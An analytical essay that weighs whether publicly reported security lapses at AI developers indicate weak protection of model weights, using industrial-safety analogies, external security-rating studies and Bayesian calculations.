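But the better system did not stay safe, because it accepted keys from the worse one. A service shared by the two teams was enough to expose the better system. An AI company's products and research may also share tools. They may share managers too, but that connection is weaker, because a shared manager only makes it more likely that both teams are careless.

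Lapses might also result from fast growth rather than culture. DeepSeek's database was open while its chatbot was becoming famous worldwide. William Wright, who runs the consultancy Closed Door Security, called it "a rookie mistake" in Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek API, chat log exposure a 'rookie' cyber error*. Claude Code was also gaining business customers quickly when its source code leaked. A product team that constantly publishes updates has many chances to publish the wrong thing, while the team looking after the training cluster may not face the same pressure.

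There is no public evidence that any AI developer has moved staff from protecting weights to fixing products, so the common argument that a rush in one area draws security staff away from another is mostly speculation for these companies. The Cyber Safety Review Board did worry about this at Microsoft. It recommended that the company's leaders consider delaying new features until security had improved, so that the two would not compete for resources. For AI developers, growth could even help security, since revenue from a successful product can fund a larger security team, and corporate customers ask hard questions about security.

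### An analogy from oil refining

A case from industrial safety illustrates the risk of judging hidden dangers by visible ones. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to form an independent panel, which BP set up and paid for under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined safety at all five of the company's American refineries. Its methods included interviews, refinery visits, document reviews and a survey, according to *Impact of BP Baker Report* (Rodriguez, 2011).

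The panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as slips and falls, from process safety, which concerns the fires, explosions and leaks that can destroy a plant. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel's central criticism was that BP mistakenly took this improvement as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. Injury rates were easy to count, but they didn't measure process safety.

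The analogy holds in that leaked keys and open databases are also easy to count but may not measure what matters most. The panel warned that time without a major accident does not mean all is well, and this applies equally to developers that have never announced a theft of weights.

The BP case is an imperfect analogy because BP's visible record was good and its hidden condition was bad, whereas critics of AI developers start from a bad visible record. If visible records are a poor guide to hidden conditions, that weakens the critics' inference too. A developer could leak blog drafts every month and still have excellent control of its weights. The BP case is a stronger warning against trusting a company with a clean public record than a reason to distrust one with a messy record.

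Unlike refineries, AI developers also have to contend with spies who look for weak points. And a refinery explosion is obvious, while a developer might never discover that someone had copied its weights.

Some of the panel's other findings support the culture argument. It found that staff at all five refineries tolerated serious departures from safe practice, according to Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions*. Some plants were better than others, as ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries* noted, but all had serious problems. The panel blamed the company's top leadership, according to EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007).

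So at BP, different sites had the same kind of weakness, while two kinds of safety diverged within the same sites. Much of the dispute about AI developers is over which of these patterns product security and weight security follow. They probably follow both in part. Managing keys and permissions is much the same job for a chatbot database as for a research cluster, so a leaked key may well be evidence of how the company manages keys elsewhere. But egress limits and two-person approval exist mainly to protect weights, and a leaked key is poor evidence of whether they work.

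As with Microsoft, establishing any of this required inside access. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*, Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, thanked BP for its cooperation and said the panel had provided "unprecedented insight" into the company's safety culture.

### Has anyone measured whether weaknesses cluster?

No peer-reviewed study appears to have tested whether security weaknesses cluster across the units of one organisation. Such a study would need auditors to score the security of several departments at each of many companies. The culture argument would have solid support if departments in the same company tended to get similar scores and companies differed widely. Finding as much variation within companies as between them would count against it.

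The closest evidence concerns products. In *Beyond Smart Homes*, Rezaei, Bayhan and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,696 published security flaws in internet-connected devices, such as cameras, routers and medical pumps, and the software around them. For each manufacturer and type of product, they calculated the share of flaws in each class, such as memory errors or passwords built into the code. They then compared these profiles using cosine similarity, which is 0 when two profiles have no classes in common and 1 when their proportions are identical.

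Suppose, for example, that half the flaws in a company's routers are memory errors and half are password problems, while all the flaws in its cameras are memory errors. The similarity is

(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) ÷ (√(0.5² + 0.5²) × 1) ≈ 0.71.

The real figures were much lower, with a median similarity of 0.17 between different types of product from the same manufacturer. The median was 0.10 for the same type of product from different manufacturers, and similarity between unrelated products was close to zero. Rezaei and colleagues concluded that a manufacturer's history of flaws is informative about its other products, and suggested shared code and development practices as the reason.

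This mildly supports the culture argument, but the profiles record only which kinds of flaw a manufacturer has and omit how many, which matters most. A careful company with ten flaws and a careless one with a thousand could have identical profiles. The gap between 0.17 and 0.10 is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers tested each group against the unrelated products but didn't test the two groups against each other. If shared code explains the pattern, it may not carry over to an AI developer, whose website and training cluster probably share little code.

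*Toward an Empirical Probabilistic Risk Manifestation Model of Organizational Cybersecurity in SMEs* (2026) uses security assessments to estimate how organisational weaknesses in small and medium-sized firms lead to technical ones. The results support a link between the two. But for seven of the eight organisational functions in the model, most of the estimated risk took the same form, "asset exposure". An outsider who finds an exposed database therefore learns little about which organisational weakness led to it, and some weaknesses would endanger model weights far more than others.

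### Which lapses point to culture?

Without inside access or better studies, outsiders can learn most from what happened before and after a lapse. Almost any organisation can make a mistake once, but when the same mistake recurs after a fix, its managers have already had a warning and a reason to act. The Claude Code packaging error, which probably happened in both 2025 and 2026, is a fairly good example. After the second leak, Anthropic told Nolan that it was introducing measures to prevent another, so a third would be stronger evidence against the company than the second was.

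Repeated errors by one team may reflect only that team's habits, so similar errors in unrelated systems are better evidence about the whole company. In both of Anthropic's March 2026 lapses, the software had a risky default setting that nobody changed. Two cases are too few to establish a company-wide habit, but enough cases like these would. The two xAI leaks, though similar, are weaker evidence of such a habit because an xAI employee caused the first and a government employee caused the second.

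A slow response can be more revealing than the lapse because it usually involves more people. xAI left a key working for two months, which is partly excusable because the first warning went to a single employee. Microsoft had no such excuse for leaving a wrong explanation uncorrected. It told the Board in November 2023 that the explanation was wrong, but it had not yet decided whether to publish a correction and took another four months to do so.

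Wiz's researchers found that many of the AI companies they tried to alert had no official channel for reports, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025). A channel requires little more than an address and someone to read the messages, so its absence suggests that nobody in charge has thought much about the matter. This is more useful for judging start-ups than for comparing the largest developers, and having a channel guarantees little. KrebsOnSecurity reported that xAI's security team first responded to GitGuardian's warning by pointing GitGuardian to the company's reporting channel.

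## Do outside signs of poor security predict breaches in other industries?

Insurers, like critics of AI developers, have to judge companies' security from outside. They can send a customer a questionnaire but can rarely inspect its systems. Several firms therefore sell external security ratings, which are scores computed from what anyone can observe over the internet, such as outdated software. Researchers have compared such signs with records of security incidents at thousands of organisations and found a link, but its strength varies widely with the sign and the kind of incident.

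### Mismanaged networks and malicious traffic

In *On the Mismanagement and Maliciousness of Networks* (2014), Zhang, Durumeric and colleagues searched the internet for eight signs of mismanagement, each a departure from published good practice. For example, some of the servers that translate web addresses into numerical ones answered requests from anybody, which lets attackers use them to flood a victim with traffic. Some websites had security certificates that browsers do not trust, and some mail servers forwarded messages for any sender. The researchers then calculated the share of each network's addresses that appeared on at least one of 12 blacklists, which list addresses that have sent spam, hosted phishing pages or malware, or scanned other machines for weaknesses.

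In the study, a score combining six of the signs of mismanagement had a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.64 with the share of blacklisted addresses, the measure of malicious activity. This correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. It was lower for each sign alone, at 0.59 for the open address servers, 0.44 for untrusted certificates and about 0.2 for most of the others.

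A correlation of 0.64 is high for data this messy, but it doesn't measure how closely a company's carelessness is related to its breaches. The networks were autonomous systems, the large blocks into which the internet is divided for routing traffic. An internet provider may run one for thousands of customers, so one block can contain many organisations. The outcome measured was malicious traffic, which usually means that ordinary criminals have infected some machines, not that anyone has stolen something valuable.

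Networks in poorer countries tended to be both worse managed and more malicious, so national wealth might have explained the link. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a causal inference algorithm that also took into account two measures of each network's business relationships. They concluded that mismanagement caused malicious activity even after allowing for these factors. The result is somewhat reassuring, although they called their four economic and business measures coarse.

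To test the argument about company culture, the researchers also checked whether different signs of mismanagement occurred in the same networks, and found only a slight tendency. Of the 28 pairs of signs, two had a moderate correlation, 14 had a weak one, and the rest were trivial or not statistically significant. The highest correlation was 0.46, between open address servers and untrusted certificates. Between untrusted certificates and badly configured mail servers, it was only 0.06. Zhang and colleagues suspected that a shared culture, including hiring and daily procedures, influences the different teams in an organisation. If so, its influence on any particular system looks small. An AI developer's website and training cluster probably have even less in common than a network's web and mail servers.

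### Forecasting reported incidents

Several of the same researchers later predicted security incidents at particular organisations. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) collected 258 features of each organisation without its cooperation. Five were signs of mismanagement from the earlier study, and 180 were daily counts of blacklisted addresses, covering 60 days each of spam, phishing and scanning. Another 72 summarised patterns in these counts, such as how long they stayed high, and the last was the organisation's size, measured in internet addresses.

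The researchers took more than 1,000 incidents from three public databases, covering August 2013 to December 2014. They trained a random forest on roughly the earlier half of the incidents and a similar number of randomly chosen organisations with no reported incident. A random forest builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their results into a probability. They tested it on the later incidents and a much larger set of organisations with no reported incident. The program therefore had to forecast incidents later than any in its training data.

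At one setting, it flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and 10% of those that did not. It did about as well when the researchers extended the forecast from one month to as much as a year. When incidents are rare, most flagged organisations will be false alarms, so the 90% figure is not the chance that a flagged organisation would have an incident.

When used alone, the five mismanagement signs were worse at predicting breaches than any other group of features, and Liu and colleagues called them "poor predictors." But in the full model they had the most weight of any group, about 32% of the total, because they added information that the other features lacked. Someone who knows of one lapse at an AI developer has much less to go on than those five signs, and far less than the full set of 258 features.

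Features recording how long and how often an organisation had bad spells also had about twice the weight of those recording how bad the spells were. Liu and colleagues took this to mean that how quickly an organisation cleans up is more revealing than how much malicious activity it has. xAI's slowness in cancelling its leaked key may be similarly revealing.

One reason to be cautious about the 90% figure is how the researchers chose and located organisations. When a hosting company ran a victim's website, the researchers often had to use the host's whole network to represent the victim. For an attack on the website of Mansfield, Ohio, for example, they used the network of Linode, a large cloud host. They drew the organisations without incidents from about 2.9 million holders of internet addresses, most of them presumably small and obscure. The program may therefore have learned partly to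 recognise networks that run public websites.

The other is the kind of incident. In the largest database, 368 of the roughly 650 incidents that the researchers categorised were attacks on web applications, and only 16 were espionage. The researchers left out physical theft and deliberate misuse by insiders, and wrote that their method was not aimed at highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives, such as the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures. The program did give Sony a high risk score, but it also scored about a tenth of the organisations without incidents above the same threshold, so this one success is weak evidence that it can predict such attacks.

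### Which signs track infected computers?

*Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) used data on 36,982 organisations collected during 2015 by the rating company Bitsight, where Jacobs worked at the time. The outcome was the number of days of botnet infection per employee at each organisation. A botnet is a group of infected computers that criminals control remotely.

The amount of file sharing over BitTorrent, which people often use to download pirated films and software, stood out for its correlation of 0.725 with the infection rate. The correlation was about 0.17 for errors in TLS, the system that encrypts web connections, and 0.14 for "risky" services open to the internet.

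The risky services included several kinds of database that accept connections from outside, so they are the closest match in these studies to DeepSeek's open database. Squaring a correlation gives a rough idea of how much of the variation it accounts for:

0.14² ≈ 0.02.

An organisation's place in the ranking for risky services therefore accounted for about 2% of the variation in the ranking for infections.

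File sharing probably predicts infections so well because it can cause them. Edwards and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that up to 35% of the files shared this way carry malware. A TLS error can hardly infect a computer, so something else must explain most of its link with infections. They suggest that both come from "security immaturity", a general failure to manage known risks. The link between TLS errors and infections was weak in this study, and critics of AI developers rely on the same kind of link when they infer from a leaked blog post that weights are poorly protected.

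The most dramatic number in the study is misleading. Edwards and colleagues reported that organisations with file sharing had 318 times as many infections per employee as otherwise similar organisations without it. In their model, that ratio applies to an organisation sharing one file per employee. But of the organisations with any file sharing, 90% shared fewer than 0.02 files per employee. At 0.02, the model gives a ratio of

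318 × 0.02^0.841 ≈ 12.

Twelve times is still a large difference, but it is less than a twenty-fifth of what they reported.

When the researchers analyzed 22 industries separately, file sharing was the only sign with a consistent effect in all of them. TLS errors mattered in only a handful. A sign that is useful for judging banks may therefore be worthless for manufacturers. None of these studies tested AI developers as a separate group.

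### Bitsight ratings and insurance claims

The largest commercial study is *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (2022), by the insurance broker and consultancy Marsh McLennan. It compared Bitsight's ratings at the start of each year from 2018 to 2021 with the incidents, including ransomware and data breaches, that Marsh McLennan's clients reported to insurers during that year.

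Bitsight supplied ratings for 365,000 organisations, but Marsh McLennan could use only the roughly 12,000 that had bought cyber insurance through it. Bitsight's promotional article, *New Study Finds Significant Correlation Between Bitsight Analytics and Cybersecurity Incidents* (Stone), leads with the larger number. The smaller group provided almost 16,000 company-years of data (a company-year is one company observed for one year). The incident rate was 2.35%, so the results depend on about 375 incidents.

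The overall rating and 13 of its components each had a statistically significant link with incidents. The table gives the results for the overall rating.

| Bitsight rating | Likelihood of an incident, compared with companies rated 750 or above |
|---|---|
| 700–750 | 1.1 times |
| 650–700 | 1.5 times |
| 500–650 | 3.2 times |
| 300–500 | 4.8 times |

A company in the lowest group was nearly five times as likely to report an incident as one in the highest. That is a useful difference for an insurer with thousands of customers, but the absolute risk was modest. The highest-rated companies had the lowest risk, so their rate must have been below the 2.35% average. The rate for the lowest-rated companies must therefore have been below

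4.8 × 2.35% ≈ 11%

a year. At least 89% of the time, even a company with a terrible rating got through the year without reporting an incident.

The strongest predictor was patching cadence, which measures how many of a company's systems have important known flaws and how quickly it fixes them. Outdated software on desktop computers came next. For most components, risk increased two to five times from the best grade to the worst. The overall rating ranked only fifth, because Bitsight had given relatively little weight to the components that predicted best. The company planned to change the weights, partly because of this study. That makes sense, but it would then need to test the new rating on new claims, because a formula usually performs better on the data used to develop it.

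The patching result, like Liu and colleagues' work, suggests that signs of how a company deals with known problems are better predictors. The studies agree less about untrusted certificates. Liu and colleagues, who were mostly predicting attacks on websites, found that these certificates were the most important sign of mismanagement, but Marsh McLennan found that certificate problems were only weakly related to insurance claims. A sign apparently predicts a failure best when both involve the same sort of system.

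Bitsight has an interest in these results because it sells the ratings, though Marsh McLennan did the analysis without giving Bitsight access to its claims data. Bitsight's page *Understand cyber risk in healthcare with cybersecurity ratings and benchmarks* calls its ratings the only ones "proven to correlate with risk of data breach". That claim looks overstated, because ISS, which sells a competing score, reported in *Managing Cyber Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) that large American companies with cyber incidents had significantly lower ISS scores than those without. ISS was also analysing its own product, so its finding deserves the same caution.

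### Hospitals, where more breaches become public

American hospitals must report any breach of health records that affects more than 500 people, so researchers have a better record of hospital breaches than of breaches in most other industries. *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) used Bitsight ratings for 257 hospitals that reported a breach between 2014 and 2019 and 331 similar hospitals that did not.

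They found that each additional rating point was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach. Over 100 points this adds up to

1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

lower odds. Their method compared each hospital's rating and breaches over time, which removed the influence of lasting differences between hospitals, such as size and location. This makes the result more convincing than a simple comparison of well-rated and badly rated hospitals.

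The probabilities in the paper are much less reliable. The results section gives a hospital with a rating of 300 a 49% chance of a breach in a given year, and one with a rating of 400 a 38% chance, but the abstract gives a range of 14% to 33%. Neither range can apply to ordinary hospitals, because Choi and Johnson deliberately built a sample in which nearly half had reported a breach. Among the roughly 4,800 hospitals they started from, they found 257 breaches over about six years, or about 1% a year. The estimates are also very imprecise. For a rating of 400, the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.5% to 74.1%.

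Newer work on hospitals helps explain when an outside sign is informative. *Beyond the click* (Atasoy, McDonough and Zhang, 2025) used archived copies of hospital websites from 2012 to 2023 to study tracking pixels, which are pieces of code that send information about visitors to companies such as Meta and Google. Pixels from outside companies appeared in 66% of observations, each covering one hospital in one year. Using pixels was associated with a 1.4-percentage-point increase in the chance of a breach the following year, compared with an average chance of 3%.

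Pixels did not predict breaches caused by lost documents or devices, and pixels that the hospital ran itself were not associated with any increase in risk. The pixels seem more likely to have created a specific risk, by sending data to outsiders, than to have been mainly a symptom of general carelessness, because careless hospitals would probably lose more laptops too. In some cases, the data sent by the pixel was itself the breach. In 2022, for example, Advocate Aurora Health reported that pixels on its website had disclosed data on 3 million patients. The study therefore supports using a visible weakness to infer related failures, but gives little support to inferring unrelated ones.

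Marti (2024) found that hospitals' choice of technology products also affected their risk. Hospitals seemed to pay little attention to security when choosing, and tended to follow their purchasing organisations or the local market leader. Some differences in breaches between hospitals may therefore reflect their suppliers more than their own habits. AI developers have a similar problem, since data taken from the start-up Mercor helped outsiders access Claude Mythos Preview.

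### Controls that outsiders cannot see

A rating company cannot observe most of the controls that protect valuable files, but insurers can at least ask about them. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) summarises a comparison between clients' answers to a security questionnaire and their later insurance claims.

Organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Each additional 25% of laptops and workstations covered by endpoint detection (software that watches for suspicious activity) was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. Organisations whose login checks resist phishing were 9% less likely to have a breach than those with weaker checks, according to Marsh McLennan. Phishing-resistant checks include the hardware keys that Anthropic requires for access to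 weights.

The result for rehearsals is the most relevant to the culture argument, because practising a response to a breach can't directly prevent one. Tom Reagan, who leads Marsh's cyber insurance business, suggested that planning also encourages better security behaviour and stronger controls. Another possibility is that well-run organisations are more likely to hold rehearsals. Either explanation supports the idea that good practices go together, though a 13% difference is small, and companies may exaggerate their security in a questionnaire that affects their insurance.

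These results also seem to vary from one study to the next. In a similar analysis in 2023, Marsh McLennan found that organisations that automatically applied secure settings to their systems were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. In 2025 the three most effective controls were endpoint detection, monitoring and staff training. Perhaps so many companies had adopted secure settings by then that having them no longer distinguished the careful ones. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) gives a similar explanation, that companies now differ in how well they use their controls rather than in whether they have them. A developer's published list of controls is therefore of limited use unless it also states how much of the company each control covers.

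### What could distort the results

Company size can produce a link between visible flaws and breaches even if carelessness plays no part. A large organisation has more servers to misconfigure, attracts more attackers and gets more press when something goes wrong. In *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches*, hospitals that had suffered breaches had 349 beds on average, compared with 225 at the others, and 61% were teaching hospitals, compared with 7% of the others. Most of the studies adjust for size, often by using the proportion of faulty systems instead of the number. Liu and colleagues used size as one of their predictors. That suits an insurer, who only needs to predict claims, but it doesn't help identify which organisations are careless.

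Ratings may also predict breaches partly because they include earlier ones. According to IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets*, Bitsight's overall rating takes account of a company's known data breaches, along with infected machines, security practices and employees' file sharing. A recently breached company may therefore have a lower rating, and if it tends to have repeated breaches, the rating will seem to predict the next one. Marsh McLennan avoided the crudest version of this problem by using ratings from the start of the year. Choi and Johnson replaced each hospital's ratings for the year after a breach with its rating from the month before. The finding about patching avoids this problem because patching cadence does not include past breaches.

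Unreported breaches could make the link between poor security and breaches look weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose that 10% of careless companies and 5% of careful ones suffer a breach each year, but the careless ones notice only 40% of their breaches while the careful ones notice 80%. Then 4% of each group would report a breach, and a researcher would find no link. If careful companies prevented most attacks and careless ones had breaches too obvious to hide, the reported figures might exaggerate the difference. The problem is worse for model weights, because their theft may go unnoticed.

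Dependence on vendors is harder to correct for. Three of the main studies used Bitsight's data, so Bitsight decided which signs to measure and which internet addresses belonged to which organisation. Its formula is proprietary. Johnson, who studied hospitals, was an early adviser to Bitsight and held options in the company, though it did not fund the research. Two of Liu's co-authors were affiliated with QuadMetrics, another security company. Vendors also have little reason to publicise a study in which their ratings predicted nothing, so the published results may be stronger than average. Still, Zhang and colleagues found a strong link without using a rating company's data, so vendors' choices are unlikely to explain the whole finding.

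### Would the same signs predict a theft of weights?

Most of the attackers behind these statistics were probably opportunists. Someone looking for machines to infect or companies to extort can scan the internet and choose whoever looks easiest, so a visible flaw makes an attack more likely. A state that wants a particular model has already chosen its target, so flaws in the developer's website matter only if they provide a way in or reflect weaknesses in the developer's internal systems.

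Liu and colleagues offer a possible reply. They interpreted their results as the likelihood that an organisation would fall victim if somebody targeted it, and thought every major organisation should assume it is a target. Leading AI developers certainly should assume this. But the researchers tested their forecasts mainly on attacks against websites, so their results may indicate how well an organisation's website withstands an attack rather than how well its training cluster does.

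Internet scans don't normally reach a training cluster or detect controls such as two-person approval and egress limits. The evidence suggests that a visible sign is less informative when it is less directly connected to the failure. File sharing, which can directly cause infections, predicted them well, whereas encryption errors predicted them poorly. Tracking pixels predicted data disclosures but not lost laptops. If this pattern holds for AI developers, a leaked key to a model store is strong evidence that the models inside it are unsafe, though a public folder of blog drafts is very weak evidence of that.

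The leading AI developers may also be too similar for ratings to separate them. Much of the predictive power in Marsh McLennan's study came from comparing companies with high ratings to companies with very low ones. Companies rated 700 to 750 were only 1.1 times as likely to report an incident as those rated above 750. If all the leading developers scored above 700, their ratings would be almost no help in identifying which was most at risk. Edwards and colleagues point out that cloud services make it harder to tell which internet addresses belong to which organisation, so the developers' heavy use of these services might also make their ratings less accurate.

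The forecasts also can't be checked with so few companies. Ten developers with the same incident rate as Marsh McLennan's clients would together report an incident about once every four years. A theft of weights should be much rarer, and there is no confirmed case at a leading developer to test a forecast against. Researchers have been wary of reusing the general model even for the energy industry, which is larger and better studied. In *Forecasting Cyber Security Incidents in Energy Delivery Systems*, Bailey and Valdes proposed adapting Liu and colleagues' method to energy companies. Although Bailey had helped to develop that method, they expected to need new measurements, predictive features and models.

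The finding that organisations that visibly neglect security have more breaches probably applies to AI developers. It has held for several outcomes, in data from different sources, and in a hospital study that controlled for lasting differences between organisations. A developer that persistently neglects its public systems is therefore more likely than a careful one to lose customers' conversations, employees' passwords or internal documents. Such a loss can also lead to a worse one, as when hackers used secrets in emails stolen from Microsoft to reach its source code. But none of the figures, such as the 4.8-fold difference in risk, can be applied to the theft of weights.

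Researchers in these studies got their best results by combining many signs, collected in the same way from every organisation, and by recording how long problems lasted. News reports about AI developers do neither. They describe single mistakes that someone happened to find at the companies that attract the most attention. Regular scans of every leading developer, with a record of how quickly each one fixed the problems found, would allow a fairer comparison.

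Even then, the comparison would be more informative about research secrets than about weights, because research secrets are often on the kinds of staff computers that these studies measured.

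## How far should one reported lapse change an estimate?

Someone who reads about a leaked key usually already has some opinion of the developer's security. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, can be used to calculate how much the report should change that opinion. The calculation depends on how often careful and careless developers have such lapses, which nobody has measured, so anyone doing it has to assume some of the numbers. It is still useful because it shows what someone would have to believe to draw a confident conclusion from a single report.

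### Bayes' rule

Let H be the hypothesis that a developer protects its weights poorly, and let E be a report of a lapse. P(H) is the probability of H before the report, and P(H|E) is the probability of H given the report. The rule is

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E|H) + P(not H) × P(E|not H)].

The probability that a developer with a reported lapse protects its weights poorly is the share of developers that have both poor protection and a reported lapse, divided by the share that have a reported lapse.

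A shorter version uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is P(E|H) ÷ P(E|not H), or how many times more probable the report is if protection is poor than if it is good. Then

odds after the report = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) points out that people who disagree about how probable a hypothesis was at the start can still agree about how strongly it predicts the evidence. A critic and a defender of an AI company could therefore agree on how much a leaked key should change both their estimates, even if they never agree on a starting estimate.

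It is easy to consider only half of the ratio, by noting that careless companies leak keys but forgetting that careful ones do too. People also confuse P(E|H) with P(H|E). In the encyclopedia's example, 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only about 8% of Americans that age died that year. Similarly, most developers that lose their weights might have leaked a key beforehand, while hardly any that leak a key go on to lose their weights.

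### A common lapse

Wiz found leaked secrets at 65% of the AI companies it examined on GitHub. Suppose that half of all developers protect their weights poorly, and that 75% of those developers leak secrets, compared with 55% of the developers with good protection. All three numbers are assumptions, chosen so that the overall rate is still 65%. A leak then raises the probability of poor protection from 50% to

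(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.55) ≈ 58%.

A critic might object that this assumes too weak a link between leaks and poor protection. The strongest possible link would be for every poorly protected developer to leak. To keep the overall rate at 65%, 30% of the well-protected ones would have to leak as well, and the probability would rise to

(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 77%.

When 65% of companies have an application-layer lapse, learning that a company had one can multiply the initial probability that it protects its weights poorly by at most 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5. Someone who started at 20% could not reasonably go above 31%, however strongly they think lapses and poor weight protection are linked.

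The 77% figure also depends on every developer with poorly protected weights having a leak. This is hard to believe, because it would mean that any developer without a leak protects its weights well. The 58% figure is more plausible because different kinds of mismanagement were weakly correlated in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

The 65% rate may not apply to the leading developers, because Wiz searched unusually hard and its list included many kinds of company. If the leading developers leak less often, a leak at one of them could be stronger evidence than it would be at a 65% rate, but only if the careless developers among them account for most of the leaks.

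Several lapses together are stronger evidence than one, but people tend to overcount them. If a leak is 75 ÷ 55 ≈ 1.36 times as likely at a developer that protects its weights poorly as at one that protects them well, three independent leaks would raise the probability of poor protection from 50% to about 72%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the leaks are independent once the quality of weight protection is known. If one badly designed release process caused all three, the second and third add little evidence about weight protection, although they may show that the company was slow to fix the process.

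### A rare lapse close to the weights

Now suppose that 6% of poorly protected developers and 1% of well-protected ones publish a key that opens their model storage. These numbers are also assumptions. Starting again from 50%, the probability of poor protection becomes

(0.5 × 0.06) ÷ (0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 86%.

The likelihood ratio is 6, which would raise the estimate of someone who defends the company from 20% to 60%, and a critic's from 80% to 96%.

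The only relevant data come from Wiz's survey of fewer than 50 companies, which described one whose leaked token gave access to private models. That is about 2%, not far from the 3.5% that the assumptions imply. But a single case can't establish the rate, or show how much more often careless companies make this mistake than careful ones. The calculation depends on that ratio.

A rare lapse is informative only if careful and careless developers suffer it at different rates. If a flaw in a widely used program exposed 1% of each group, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the estimate should not change. A published key that opens model storage is informative because a careful developer has several chances to prevent such an exposure. It could keep the key out of public code, limit what the key opens and reject requests from unknown networks.

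Anyone who finds a working key of this kind can copy the models it gives access to, so no one needs Bayes' rule to judge how well those models are protected. The 86% is an estimate of how badly the company protects the rest of its weights.

### Why most flagged companies may be safe

Both calculations estimate the chance that a developer's protection is poor, not the chance that the developer will suffer a breach, which depends heavily on how common breaches are.

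The program built by Liu and colleagues flagged 90% of the organisations that later had an incident and 10% of those that did not. Suppose someone uses it on 10,000 firms, of which 1%, or 100, will be breached within a year. It flags 90 of those 100. It also flags 990 of the other 9,900. So the chance that a flagged firm will be breached is

90 ÷ (90 + 990) ≈ 8%.

The flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 9, and makes a breach about eight times as probable. Even so, more than nine out of ten flagged firms would not have a breach that year.

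The same thing happens in drug testing. In an example from the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem*, 3% of a population use heroin, and a test detects 95% of users but also gives a positive result for 10% of non-users. A randomly chosen person who tests positive has only about a 23% chance of being a user.

The assumed base rate of 1% is open to challenge. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which draws on a database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents, put the yearly chance of an incident at 9.3% for a typical firm and 8.4% for one in the information sector. These estimates are deliberately high because Cyentia counted only organisations that already had an incident in its database. The table applies the program's 90% and 10% to several base rates.

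| Base rate | Chance of an incident in a year | Chance for a flagged firm |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 1% | 8% |
| Marsh McLennan's insurance clients | 2.35% | 18% |
| Cyentia Institute, information sector | 8.4% | 45% |
| Cyentia Institute, typical firm | 9.3% | 48% |

So the same flag can mean a small risk or a nearly even chance. In practice, the program's accuracy would probably also differ between populations.

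Nobody knows the base rate for theft of a leading model's weights. If it were 0.1% a year, and if a flag were as informative about these thefts as it was about the mostly web-based incidents that Liu and colleagues studied, a flagged developer would have about a 0.9% chance of theft in a given year. The developer would still be unlikely to lose its weights that year, but the loss could be so serious that even this small chance might justify a great deal of spending on security.

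### Who gets tested and what gets reported

The calculations so far do not account for how lapses become known. Outsiders examine some developers much more closely than others, and this difference matters most when people compare companies.

Security researchers choose their own targets, often famous ones. Wiz examined DeepSeek because the company was suddenly in the news. *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013) describes the results of such choices in software. Christey and Martin both helped run large public databases of security flaws, and they were tired of people counting entries to decide which product was safest.

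In August 2008, they wrote, one researcher with a simple method for finding one type of flaw caused a spike in the records for that type. From 2012, two researchers caused a similar spike in the count for a single product. Another researcher, who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, began keeping his findings private because they gave his new business an advantage. In each case, researchers' actions changed the counts while the software remained as secure as before.

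A medical example suggests how large this effect can be. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of studies of blood clots, found a clot rate of 5.5% where doctors looked for clots only when a patient's condition gave them a reason to. The rate was 15.1% in a group given a routine scan on the seventh day and 20.7% in a group scanned twice a week. The groups contained different patients, so scanning may not explain the whole difference, but the review describes it as a likely major cause.

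A company with more public code also has more places to leave a key. Suppose each public repository independently has a 1% chance of containing a leaked secret if the developer is careful and a 3% chance if the developer is careless. The table shows how likely each kind of developer is to have at least one leak.

| Public repositories | Careful developer | Careless developer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
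| 10 | 10% | 26% | 2.7 |
| 200 | 87% | 99.8% | 1.2 |

Even a careful developer with 200 repositories will probably leak something, so a single leak is weak evidence of carelessness. If the probability of carelessness starts at 50%, a leak raises it to 73% for the small developer but only to 54% for the large one. The number of leaks per repository would be a better measure than whether the company has ever had a leak.

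Similarly, if researchers examine famous companies more closely regardless of how careful they are, a company's fame does not by itself make a particular lapse less informative. But the famous company will have more known lapses than an equally careless rival that nobody examined, and almost every company will have at least one known lapse if it is examined closely enough.

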